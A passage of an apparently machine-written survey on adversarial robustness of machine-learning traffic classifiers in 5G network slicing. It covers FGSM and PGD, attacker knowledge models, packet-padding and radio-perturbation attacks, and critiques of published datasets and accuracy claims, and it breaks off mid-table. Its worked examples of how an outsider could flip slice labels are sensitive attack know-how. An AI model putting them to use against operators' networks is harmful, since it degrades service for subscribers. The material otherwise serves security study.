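# Adversarial robustness of machine-learning traffic classifiers in wireless network slicing

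## Network slicing and adversarial inputs: the background

Network slicing divides one physical mobile network into several logical networks, or slices, each with its own performance guarantees. The slices share the same antennas, cables and computers, so an operator can meet the different needs of phones, vehicles and electricity meters without building a separate network for each. The technique arrived with the fifth generation of mobile networks (5G).

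A slice is useful only if the right traffic travels on it. One way to sort traffic is with a slice traffic classifier, a learned model that uses measurements of a signal, connection or device to assign it to a service class or slice. An attacker can make many kinds of machine-learning classifier give a wrong output by deliberately altering the input, often very slightly. A classifier's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps giving correct outputs when inputs are altered in this way. Few published attacks target a classifier that outputs a slice label, so much of the evidence comes from related systems: classifiers of radio modulation, protocols or interference, and learning agents that allocate network resources.

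### The path of a packet

Before a phone sends a packet of a video call, it must match the packet to a slice. *5G Network Slicing* (2023), guidance from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, describes the standard mechanism. The phone holds a set of routing rules, the application supplies a description of its traffic, and the modem (or, in some designs, the operating system) looks for a rule that fits the description.

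The phone then sends the packet by radio to a base station, which serves nearby user devices. The base station allocates its radio capacity in resource blocks, each a small unit of frequency and time. Blocks are limited, so a block allocated to the video call is unavailable to other slices. The packet then crosses transport links to the core network, where a component called the user plane function forwards it over the internet to the other caller. Separate functions in the core select slices, authenticate devices for them and control how many devices each slice admits.

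A slice runs along this whole path, and a fast radio link alone does not make a fast connection. *From Classification to Optimization* (Groen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements from working 5G networks in which the core was the main bottleneck for speed and delay.

The standards recognise three service classes. Enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB) offers high data rates for uses such as video streaming. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) offers very short delays and high reliability, usually at low data rates; autonomous driving is the usual example. Massive machine-type communication (mMTC) connects large numbers of low-rate devices, such as sensors. An operator's slices may follow these classes, but *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on machine learning in 5G, also mentions designs that slice by application.

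A service level agreement (SLA) sets out the measurable performance that the operator has promised for a slice. One measure is the packet delay budget, the maximum time a packet may take between the user device and the edge of the core. A standard profile that NSA and CISA reproduce has a packet delay budget of 150 milliseconds, a packet error rate of one in a hundred and a guaranteed bit rate. An operator that misses the agreed levels faces penalties. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker can therefore hurt an operator without stealing anything, by making the service worse.

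Slicing does not reliably confine such damage to one slice. NSA and CISA warn that slicing is not principally a security mechanism, and they list denial of service in one slice affecting the others among their open concerns.

### Why operators would use a learned classifier

Routing rules on the phone already match traffic to slices, so a network can run slices without a learned model. The first reason to add one is that operators do not control what devices declare. Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026), in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, observe that operators rarely administer the devices on their networks, so they have to classify traffic in transit. Groen and colleagues add that device-initiated slicing often involves manual or negotiated assignment, which adds overhead, and they prefer to let the network decide.

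Network traffic has become harder to classify. Operators once read the type of traffic from port numbers, which identify the service at each end of a connection. That stopped working as applications moved onto web protocols and cloud providers put unrelated services behind a single address. Operators then turned to deep packet inspection, which searches packet contents for known patterns, but encryption now hides much of that content. *BiLCNet* (2025), a paper on classifying encrypted 5G traffic, describes both methods as insufficient for mobile networks.

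The size of packets, the time between them and the direction they travel remain visible when traffic is encrypted. Voice calls and file downloads differ in these features, and a model can learn to tell them apart from labelled examples.

Demand also changes quickly as people join and leave a cell, start streams and end calls, so a fixed division of resource blocks can leave one slice short while another has blocks to spare. Groen and colleagues built a system that classifies each device's traffic in near-real time, moves devices between slices to match, and reassigns the blocks. They ran it with up to ten user devices in Colosseum, a large emulator of radio networks. Commercial networks differ from an emulator, and the 5G standards leave much of the implementation of slicing to operators and vendors, so a given sliced network may not contain such a system. In networks that do, a wrong label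 puts a device on the wrong slice, and the label depends on traffic from devices the operator does not control.

### Adversarial examples

Write f for a trained classifier and x for an input, a list of numbers such as the packet sizes and arrival times of one connection. Suppose that f(x) is the correct class. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

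while the true class of x + δ is still the true class of x. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change. Researchers often measure δ by the largest change to any single number in the list; for radio signals they may state the budget as signal power instead.

Without the condition that the true class stays the same, the definition would be trivial, because it would also cover correct label changes. A phone that ends a video call and starts downloading a file should receive a different label, whereas in an attack the label changes while the call continues. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, such as the low-delay slice, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

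An attacker who knows the model can find δ with the same calculus that trained it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise L. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing so in one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

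x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input x. For each number in x, it gives the direction and rate at which L would change. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each number moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, so small changes to many inputs can add up. For example, 128 I/Q samples, which are pairs of numbers that record a radio signal's amplitude and phase over time, give the model 256 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker changes each input by 0.02, with the same sign as its weight. Each change adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the score, and together they add 256 × 0.002 = 0.512.

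If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, and its typical size is √256 × 0.002 = 0.032, a sixteenth of the aligned sum. Suppose a score above zero means URLLC, a score below zero means eMBB, and a signal has a score of 0.3. Random changes of this size will almost never alter the label, but changes aligned against the weights lower the score to −0.212 and flip the label.

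The aligned sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random sum grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,024 inputs, the aligned sum would be 2.048 and the random sum 0.064. A classifier that tolerates ordinary radio noise may therefore fail against a deliberate signal of the same power.

For a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst possible change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. They argued that deep neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as "currently generally accepted", but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*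 (2019) tested the assumption directly and found that networks were less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works on deep networks. The linear model shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

Because a deep network bends, the gradient at the starting point soon goes out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps, of size α, and recomputing the gradient after each one:

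xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. When the budget limits each number separately, projection clips each number to its allowed range. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005, a number whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit after four steps and stays there. If the sign changes, the number may reverse direction before reaching its limit.

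In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the result of projected gradient descent (PGD) depends on its starting point. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from two image datasets, but the conjecture helps explain why researchers in other fields, including radio, use PGD as a standard test.

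### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and the gradient requires the model. Attackers with less knowledge have to choose their changes in other ways.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the model | Access to its output | How the attacker chooses a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full | Can compute it | Follows the gradient |
| Black-box | Little or none | May be able to query it | Tries inputs and adjusts them |
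| Surrogate-based | Enough data to train an imitation | Sometimes, to collect labels | Attacks the imitation, then reuses the result |
| Myopic | A guess at some input features | None | Guesses |

Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. NIST reports that even black-box attackers, using recent techniques, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Surrogate attacks work because an input that misleads one model often misleads another that learned the same task, a property that researchers call transferability.

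NIST also calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they use only the interfaces open to any customer. That reasoning suits an online image-recognition service, which returns a label to anyone who uploads a picture, but it applies poorly to a mobile network. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* that only the network uses its classifier's output, so a radio attacker has to infer the output from radio activity, such as whether a base station starts to transmit. The attacker's receiver is also in a different place from the target's, so it records a different version of the same signal. A surrogate model trained on these recordings can only approximate the target classifier.

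Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the usual attacker models presuppose a break-in to the operator's own systems, which is difficult and costly. They propose instead a myopic attacker, who controls only their own user devices, guesses some of the input features, and sees neither the training data nor the model's output. The attacker can't infer the output from the service their phone receives, because that service also depends on what every other device is doing. The attacker can only send more packets or longer ones, without knowing whether this works.

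Myopic attacks are crude but easy to mount, since a valid subscription is usually enough to join the network and one person can bring many devices. Using public datasets for six 5G tasks, including slice allocation, Apruzzese and colleagues found that these attacks could degrade the models, though less than white-box and black-box attacks do. For a classifier deep inside an operator's network, the myopic attacker is the most plausible outsider, and a white-box result is better treated as a stress test. An attack using a surrogate model becomes more plausible when the effects of the network's decisions can be observed over the air.

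Attacks also differ in when they act. Evasion alters inputs to cause a trained model to misclassify them. Poisoning corrupts the training data, so the model learns errors that persist after deployment. The two can overlap in traffic classification because operators have to retrain their models on fresh traffic as applications change, and that traffic may include an attacker's. Packets padded to evade the current model can then poison its retrained version. A backdoor attack requires the attacker to plant a trigger pattern in the training data and later add the same pattern to an input.

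### Changing features and changing the world

FGSM treats the input as a list of numbers that the attacker may edit at will. An outsider has no way to edit numbers inside an operator's classifier. They can change what their device sends, and the network computes the features from that. Let φ(x) stand for the features that the network computes from traffic x. Apruzzese and colleagues separate two kinds of attack, which in this notation are

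f(φ(x) + δ) ≠ f(φ(x)) for a change to the features, and
f(φ(x + δ)) ≠ f(φ(x)) for a change to the traffic itself.

Changing a classifier's input features is different from changing the traffic they describe. Suppose a flow record, which summarizes one communication session, lists 10 packets, 8,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 800 bytes. A gradient step might raise the mean to 850 and leave the other two entries unchanged, but no real session could produce that record. To reach a mean of 850 with 10 packets, an attacker has to send 500 extra bytes, which also raises the total and may lengthen the session. These side effects can change features that the attacker does not know exist, and may help or spoil the attack.

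NIST reports the same difficulty in work on network intrusion and malicious domains, where methods from image recognition produced examples that no real traffic could match. Researchers can respect these limits without attacking a live network. Apruzzese and colleagues alter recorded packets before the software extracts any features. They require that the attacker be able to make the change, that dependent values stay consistent, and that the packets remain valid. A TCP payload, for example, must stay between 0 and 1,500 bytes.

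Sagduyu and colleagues note that a wireless attacker can only transmit on top of the signal that reaches the classifier, not replace it. The attacking signal also passes through its own radio channel before it arrives, so a δ that works when added to recorded samples may have a different shape when it reaches a real receiver.

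## What a slice traffic classifier reads and decides

Network equipment captures traffic, software computes features from it, a slice traffic classifier turns the features into a label, and another component acts on the label. The capture point strongly affects security because it determines who can change the features. A neighbour with a radio transmitter, a subscriber with a phone and an intruder in the operator's software can each reach different capture points.

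### Four kinds of input

The earliest capture point is the antenna. Many proposed classifiers assume O-RAN, a radio access network architecture with open interfaces between components from different vendors. An O-RAN base station has a radio unit at the antenna, a distributed unit that schedules transmissions, and a central unit that manages connections and delivers packets. The radio unit converts the incoming signal to I/Q samples and sends them to the distributed unit. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that software often processes the raw samples at the base station because sending them further into the network could saturate its links and expose what users are sending.

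Instead of the samples, some systems send on a spectrogram, which is an image of signal power by time and frequency. Software cuts the samples into short segments and applies a Fourier transform to each one to get the power at each frequency. The image is smaller than the samples and omits their phase, so it suits tasks such as spotting interference but not decoding a message. Anyone with a transmitter in range can add energy to the samples, and so to the image, without a subscription.

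The distributed and central units also report key performance measurements (KPMs), which are statistics such as throughput or buffer size, summarized over a period. These reports go to the near-real-time RIC, a radio network controller that hosts applications called xApps and acts within 10 milliseconds to one second. The base station measures these statistics, so a subscriber can change them only by sending different traffic. Software inside the network may be able to change them more directly. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) describes a testbed in which one xApp writes KPMs to a database and another reads them to set slicing policy. An intruder who could write to that database could alter the KPMs without sending any traffic.

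Flow records come from further along the path, usually from the core network or the transport links. Software creates them by grouping packets that share the same source and destination addresses, ports and transport protocol. Ganiuly and Bolatbek built a small example in *Slice-Aware Spoofing Detection in 5G Networks Using Lightweight Machine Learning* (2025). They copied every packet at the user plane function to a monitoring computer, grouped the packets over two-second windows and computed 12 statistics, including variation in packet timing and burst intensity. The phone and the remote server can both alter such statistics. An xApp generally cannot use flow records because the near-real-time RIC does not receive the addresses and ports, as Groen and colleagues point out.

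Some classifiers use declared attributes rather than traffic data. These attributes, such as the type of device, its intended use or the delay it can tolerate, may come from the device or application, or from the operator's subscriber records. A device can easily change the attributes it supplies, but falsifying a subscriber record requires access to the operator's systems or a false registration.

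| Input | Who produces it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| I/Q samples, spectrograms | Radio unit; software at the base station | The sending device, or any transmitter in range |
| KPMs | Distributed and central units | The device, through its traffic and radio conditions; an intruder in the controller or its database |
| Flow records | Monitoring equipment in the core or transport network | The device, the remote server, or an intruder on the path |
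| Declared attributes | Device, application or subscriber database | The device's user; an intruder in the operator's records |

### From a phone recording to a slice label

TRACTOR, which Groen and colleagues tested in the Colosseum emulator, classifies KPMs. To build its training data, the researchers first recorded 447 minutes of traffic on a Google Pixel 6 Pro connected to commercial 5G networks, over many days and in several places. They labelled each recording by the application in use: eMBB for video streaming, browsing and file transfers; URLLC for voice calls, video calls and augmented reality; and mMTC for text messages and the background traffic of an idle phone.

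These labels are looser than the standard class definitions. The mMTC recordings contain no sensor or meter traffic, although Groen and colleagues argue that background traffic fits the definition because it is slow, tolerates delay and comes from many applications. Most of the URLLC time is Google Meet calls, which are very different from vehicle control. A single walking session supplies 57 of the roughly 121 URLLC minutes, and every eMBB recording comes from a stationary phone. A model trained on this data could learn the traffic patterns of a few applications, or traces of movement in the packet timing, and still score well.

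The researchers then replayed the recordings in Colosseum. They kept each packet's length, timing and direction but replaced its payload with random bytes for privacy. The emulated base station ran software derived from a 4G system and reported 31 KPMs every 250 milliseconds. The researchers removed identifiers, the current slice, the scheduling policy, and measurements such as received signal strength that have no meaningful value in the emulator. The remaining 17 KPMs include bit rates, packet counts, queue lengths, signal quality, and the resource blocks that a device requested and received.

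The model's input is a window of T consecutive reports, arranged as a grid of T rows and 17 columns. The researchers tried T = 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, which correspond to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. The longest window holds 64 × 17 = 1,088 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The window slides forward one report at a time, so once it has filled, the model outputs a new classification every 250 milliseconds.

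The classifier assigns traffic to one of four classes: eMBB, URLLC, mMTC or control. The control class covers periods when a device stays connected but exchanges no application data. These pauses occur in every kind of traffic. For example, a person reading a web page may send nothing for several seconds, and a short window that falls within the pause looks the same whatever the person was doing before it.

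TRACTOR's first model was a convolutional neural network with one convolutional layer of 20 filters. Each filter spanned four consecutive values of one KPM, so it detected short patterns such as a rise in queue length. A layer of 512 units combined the results, and the output layer gave a log-probability for each class.

*MEGATRON* (Belgiovine, Gu and colleagues, 2024) replaced this network with a transformer, the kind of model behind most language models. The transformer treats each row of 17 KPMs as one input token and computes a representation of it that takes the other rows into account, so it can relate a burst at the start of a window to a pause near the end. A layer of 256 units and a four-class output layer follow. Inference takes less than a millisecond on a graphics processor and about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the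 window to fill.

They also tried to clean up the labels. They averaged all the known control windows into a template C and measured how far other windows lay from it. If X is a window from an eMBB, URLLC or mMTC recording, it becomes a control window when

‖X − C‖₂ < μ*,

where μ* is the mean distance of known control windows from C. This moves the silent stretches of a video stream out of the eMBB class. During live use, the same test checks whether a window that the model calls control really is close to the template.

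### Why accuracy falls on new traffic

Offline, the transformer's average accuracy rose from about 80% with one-second windows to over 99% with sixteen-second windows. The convolutional network reached about 95% at the longest setting. For the online test, the researchers recorded new traffic, replayed it through Colosseum and ran the classifier as an xApp. Belgiovine and colleagues obtained these accuracies for the version trained with filtered labels:

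| Window | eMBB | mMTC | URLLC | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 37.8% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| 2 seconds | 58.7% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 75.6% |
| 4 seconds | 48.2% | 82.2% | 83.8% | 71.4% |
| 8 seconds | 81.2% | 85.9% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| 16 seconds | 85.9% | 98.4% | 78.5% | 87.6% |

The means in the last column are calculated from the published class accuracies. Belgiovine and colleagues report an average online accuracy of about 90% across all window lengths, but the fifteen figures average 78%, or 80% without filtering. Averaging the best result for each of the three classes does give a number near 90%, but an operator could not achieve this in practice, because choosing the best window for a device would require already knowing its traffic class. The fairest comparison is for the sixteen-second model, whose accuracy fell from over 99% offline to about 88% online.

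Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers divided the data, which means a model can do well in validation by memorising the recordings. Consecutive sixteen-second windows share 63 of their 64 rows. The researchers shuffled all the windows before assigning 80% to training and 20% to validation, so near-copies ended up in both sets. The chance that a validation window has neither of its immediate neighbours in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% have at least one almost identical training example.

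The overlap also grows with window length, since consecutive one-second windows share only three of their four rows. Some of the offline improvement from longer windows may therefore come from the split. Longer windows do help somewhat, because the online mean also rose, from 70% to 88%. Neither paper reports an offline test that splits the data by recording, which would separate the two effects.

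The new traffic also differed from the old in ordinary ways. People use applications differently from day to day, and Belgiovine and colleagues note that replaying traffic under varying network conditions can produce different KPM patterns. They suggest that eMBB and mMTC are hard to tell apart in short windows because both come in bursts, whereas calls send data steadily. Their online test used only one new recording for each traffic type. The thousands of overlapping windows from each recording are not independent tests, so one unusual video session could account for much of the poor eMBB result.

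The filter raised offline accuracy by about 8% on average but slightly lowered the overall online average. Belgiovine and colleagues suspect that it removes too much when windows are short. They also report that the distance test confirmed 99.7% of control labels from the filtered model, compared with 86.4% from the unfiltered one. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the filtered model was trained on labels that the same test produced.

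The online figures are a better starting point for studies of attacks. A sixteen-second classifier that is wrong about one time in eight on ordinary new traffic already makes so many errors that a modest attack could be hard to distinguish from them.

### Where a label could change the outcome

A standard 5G network identifies each slice by a code called an S-NSSAI (single network slice selection assistance information), which contains a service type and, optionally, a second number that distinguishes slices of the same type. When a phone registers, it can send the codes of the slices it wants. The core network compares them with the user's subscription and returns the codes the phone may use. Each data session belongs to one of those slices, and routing rules on the phone match applications to sessions.

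According to Mayhoub and colleagues, the core uses subscription data to authenticate the device and determine which slices it may access. A phone therefore should not gain an unsubscribed slice just by asking for it. The slice must also exist along the whole path. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* reports that end-to-end slicing worked with three open-source core networks when the settings matched at the device, the base station and the core.

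The subscription check determines which slices a device may use, but it does not examine the traffic the device sends. If a subscription allows both an eMBB slice and a URLLC slice, a phone with altered routing rules could send a large download over the low-delay URLLC slice. A learned label could help the network detect this mismatch, or choose between the two slices when the device has not specified one. If the label is used only within the subscription's limits, a wrong label could not by itself give a device access to a forbidden slice.

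In TRACTOR, by contrast, the xApp sends the label to the base station, which moves the device to the matching slice. Groen and colleagues had to modify the base-station software to allow this while the network was running. Their control messages change how the base station treats the device, but a full change of slice would also need matching settings in the core network.

The classifier's labels can also affect how many resource blocks each slice receives. In TRACTOR, a separate learning agent divides the blocks. Every 250 milliseconds it reads the number of devices in each slice and the current division of blocks, then either keeps that division or moves one small group of blocks, usually three, from one slice to another. The agent scored 0.631 on an average of service measures chosen for each slice, compared with 0.609 for settings chosen by an expert and 0.588 for random choices. It does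 not examine the traffic itself, so if the classifier puts a video stream in the mMTC slice, the agent counts one more mMTC device and one fewer eMBB device, and may move blocks accordingly.

The label can then affect the classifier's later inputs. Bit rate, queue length and the number of blocks received are among the 17 KPMs, and all three depend on the device's slice. Replayed traffic captures only part of this loop because the replay tool sends each packet at its recorded time, whereas a real video application would lower its picture quality or slow down when its connection worsened.

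Other designs give the xApp similar powers. In *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), xApps set each slice's share of resource blocks and choose one of three scheduling methods for dividing them among users. The base station still makes the fastest scheduling decisions, so an xApp affects a device's service by setting rules for its slice but does not choose exactly when the device transmits.

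There is little evidence that working networks use slice traffic classifiers. The survey by Mayhoub and colleagues covers several besides TRACTOR, including one trained using a digital twin (a software replica of a network) and another trained using a network simulator. Its descriptions of these systems do not mention a commercial operator using a classifier's output to assign subscribers to slices. An operator may do this without publishing it, but the public results come from emulators, simulators and laboratory networks. Attacks on these systems show what could go wrong in a design but give little indication of how many subscribers are exposed today.

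### What the datasets can show

Much of the literature on slice classification reports accuracy close to 100%. Interpreting such a score requires knowing how the dataset's makers produced its rows, many of which describe types of service and are not based on any actual traffic.

DeepSlice, a deep-learning model from 2019, is an early example. Its developers, Thantharate, Beard and colleagues, published a dataset covering eMBB, URLLC and the Internet of Things (*CRAWDAD umkc/networkslicing5g*). Groen and colleagues object that DeepSlice's inputs neither come from real 5G traffic nor match the measurements available to an O-RAN controller.

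A table of attributes can make classification almost trivial. Malkoc and Kholidy (2023), in *5G Network Slicing: Analysis of Multiple Machine Learning Classifiers*, used a table of 31,584 rows from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle. Its columns include packet loss, packet delay and yes-or-no entries for uses such as healthcare, public safety and smartphones. In the sample rows they print, smartphones belong to slice 1 and public-safety devices to slice 3, so a model needs to learn little more than which use goes with which slice. The delays take round values such as 10, 50, 100 and 300, which resemble service targets more than measurements.

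Five of the models Malkoc and Kholidy trained scored 100%. Their paper also reproduces a comparison by the dataset's author, in which 24 of 27 methods reached an accuracy of 1.00. One of the 24 averages the rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. A dummy baseline model scored 39%.

The neural network reached an accuracy of only 53% in one account of the experiment. A model that always predicted "slice 1" would score the same, because that slice accounts for 3,360 of the 6,317 test rows. The network had a single output for three classes, and its loss became negative during training. This suggests a mistake in the set-up, so the low accuracy does not show that the data is hard to classify.

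Synthetic data raises a similar problem. *SliceVision-F2I* (2025) converts network measurements into images by four methods, one of them based on branching fractals, and reports perfect classification with standard neural networks. The conversion can make a pattern easier for a particular network to learn, but it cannot add information about the slice that the measurements lacked. If the images can be classified perfectly, the generated classes must already be separable in the underlying data, unless the conversion used the labels, and classes in data from real users may be harder to separate.

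Testbeds produce real packets, but a script may still set their size and timing. In the network that Ganiuly and Bolatbek built, eMBB traffic consists of large file transfers, URLLC traffic is 50 to 200 messages a second, each with 64 bytes of content, and mMTC traffic is three to five packets every 30 to 120 seconds. They used the data to separate genuine traffic from forged traffic and made no claim about recognising slices. If someone reused the data for slice classification, counting packets would separate URLLC from mMTC almost perfectly.

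TRACTOR's recordings are more realistic because people and ordinary applications generated them. Accuracy fell when the researchers tested on new recordings, so the dataset is more informative than a table on which nearly every method succeeds. But it covers only one phone model and a few applications.

Even a perfect score on realistic data would leave robustness unmeasured. For an input x with correct label y, the two quantities are

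clean accuracy = the probability that f(x) = y, and
robust accuracy = the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ that the attacker may make.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can choose to change nothing. It can be far lower, however. For example, a model that assigns slices using only the public-safety entry might classify every unaltered row correctly but fail whenever a device declares the wrong use.

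Even when classes are well separated, robustness depends on how many packets an attacker can add. For example, a classifier for the scripted traffic above could label any small-packet flow with more than 50 packets in two seconds as URLLC. Genuine URLLC flows have at least 100 messages in that time, and mMTC flows have at most five packets. This classifier is perfect on clean data. An attacker limited to ten extra packets can't get an mMTC flow labeled URLLC, but one who can add 50 always can. At 64 bytes each, those 50 packets total only 3,200 bytes.

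## Radio signals designed to mislead a classifier

An outsider needs only a transmitter in range to attack a classifier that reads I/Q samples or spectrograms. Their transmit power limits how much they can perturb the classifier's input, and the wireless channel alters everything they send before the classifier receives it.

### What the receiver picks up

Let s be the signal from a legitimate device and δ the signal that the attacker transmits at the same time. The receiver records

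r = h·s + g·δ + n

Here h is the channel from the device to the receiver, g is the channel from the attacker to the same receiver, and n is random noise. A channel is the combined effect of distance, obstacles and reflections on a signal. In the simplest case, h and g are each a single complex number whose magnitude scales the signal's amplitude and whose angle shifts its phase. If reflections arrive at different delays, each channel also spreads the signal over time.

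The textbook definition of an adversarial example adds δ directly to the input, which assumes that g = 1. The linear classifier from the background section shows how an attack can fail when g has another value. Its score was 0.3, and the perturbation lowered it by 0.512, enough to change the label. If the attacker's channel halves the amplitude, the score falls by only 0.256 and the label stays the same. If the channel reverses the phase, the same transmission raises the score to 0.812, making the classifier more confident in the correct label. At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the wavelength is about 8.6 centimetres, so lengthening the path by 4.3 centimetres reverses the phase.

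Timing matters for the same reason. Each number in δ is meant for one particular sample of s, and if δ arrives late, each number lines up with a different sample. At 20 million samples a second, one sample lasts 50 nanoseconds, in which a radio wave travels 15 metres.

Power ratios are given in decibels, where 10 dB is a factor of ten and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the received signal with the noise, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares the received perturbation with the same noise. Subtracting the SNR from the PNR gives the perturbation's power relative to the signal. For example, if the SNR is 10 dB and the perturbation is as strong as the noise (a PNR of 0 dB), the perturbation is 10 dB below the signal, or one tenth of its power.

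A perturbation budget given as ε can also be converted into power. FGSM moves both numbers of every I/Q pair by ε, which adds a power of 2ε² per sample. Doubling ε therefore requires four times the power, an increase of 6 dB. These powers are measured at the receiver, so in open space an attacker who moves twice as far away must transmit four times as much power to deliver the same perturbation.

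### Input-specific, universal and channel-aware perturbations

FGSM and PGD compute a separate perturbation for each stretch of signal. These input-specific perturbations use power efficiently but are hard to transmit in time. A window of 512 samples lasts 25.6 microseconds at 20 million samples a second, and an attacker who waits to record all of it is too late to alter it. The method is more practical when the attacker knows the signal in advance, as the sender does, or when the signal repeats.

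A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the classifier's label for most signals. The attacker can compute it beforehand and transmit it repeatedly without listening to s. Because it must work on many signals, it is usually less effective against each one at a given power. A class-universal perturbation is a compromise that uses one δ for each type of signal.

Channel-aware attacks account for g, the channel gain from the attacker to the receiver. If g is a single known number and p is the perturbation the attacker wants at the receiver, they transmit δ = p/g. This corrects the phase and amplitude, but a weak channel requires more transmit power. When g has size 0.1, δ needs 100 times the power of p. An attacker who knows only the range of likely channels can choose the δ that does the most damage on average across them. Either of the other methods can also be made channel-aware.

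Early work concentrated on classifiers that identify a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes bits in the amplitude, phase or frequency of a radio wave. Sadeghi and Larsson published white-box and black-box attacks on such a classifier in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2019). Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues then designed attacks that account for the channel, in a 2020 conference paper and in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2022). The 2022 paper also covers a broadcast attack, which accounts for several channels at once. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the black-box attacker in the 2020 paper did much less damage than the white-box one, but did better after sensing the spectrum to learn about the victim's channel.

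It is hard for an attacker to learn g exactly, because receivers don't report their channels to outsiders. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, instead trained a neural network to generate perturbations that still work after passing through a simulated channel. The generator takes random noise and the name of a modulation, and outputs a candidate δ. Software removes the frequencies outside the signal's band, adds δ to a signal, passes the sum through the channel model and feeds the result to the classifier. Training adjusts the generator's parameters to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The trained generator can then produce a library of perturbations for a transmitter to add in real time.

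The tests used eight digital modulations in a simulated channel with one strong direct path, a weaker reflection and noise. At low SNR, the channel's effects overwhelmed every attack. From about −8 dB upward, the generated perturbations did more damage than an ordinary universal perturbation but less than FGSM or PGD, which had the advantage of access to each signal in advance. The generated perturbations were also harder to notice on a spectrum display, where energy outside the signal's band is easy to see. About 8% of their energy fell outside the band, compared with at least 44% for the other methods.

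In this experiment, however, the sender adds the perturbation to stop an eavesdropper from identifying the modulation. The signal and perturbation therefore travel together, stay synchronised and undergo the same phase rotation, and the receiver records h·(s + δ) + n. An outsider's perturbation arrives by a different path and has neither advantage, so the result is more relevant to a device disguising its own transmissions than to an outsider interfering with someone else's.

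### Attacks on protocol and modulation classifiers

In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) studied attacks by an outsider. Their main case is shared spectrum, where Wi-Fi and cellular networks use the same unlicensed band and a receiver must identify which protocol is in use. They generated Wi-Fi, LTE (4G) and 5G signals in MATLAB at an SNR of 15 dB and cut them into 15,000 windows of 512 I/Q pairs. On clean signals, three recurrent networks, which process samples in sequence, reached about 91% accuracy, and a convolutional network reached 97%.

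Each protocol appears in only one configuration. For instance, all the Wi-Fi signals use the same simple modulation and coding rate. Consecutive windows also start only one sample apart, so they are almost identical. The accuracies on clean signals may therefore overstate how well the classifiers would perform in a real band, where signals would vary far more.

In the white-box test, an FGSM perturbation with 0.4% of the signal's power reduced one recurrent network's accuracy to 62%. Accuracy fell to 44% with 1.5% of the power and to 13% with 6.2%, which is below the 33% expected from random guessing among three equally common protocols. The convolutional network was the most accurate on clean signals but the least accurate once ε passed 0.1.

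Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler use "stealthy" in their title for perturbations more than 10 dB below the signal, because an earlier detector could find interference at 10 dB below. The perturbation that reduced accuracy to 13% meets this definition, at 12.1 dB below the signal. But the noise is 15 dB below the signal, so this perturbation is almost twice as strong as the noise, and a more sensitive detector might detect it.

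The researchers computed perturbations on a surrogate model and tested them on the target to find out how much an attacker needs to know about the target. The table gives the target's accuracy for the recurrent protocol classifier. DeepFool iteratively moves the input toward the nearest boundary between classes and stops when the label changes, so the power of its perturbations varies. The FGSM perturbations had 6.2% of the signal's power in every row.

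| Attacker's model | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under DeepFool | DeepFool's power, relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 12.8% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Same design, different random start | 19.7% | 38.4% | 7.7% |
| Same layers, different sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% | 7.2% |
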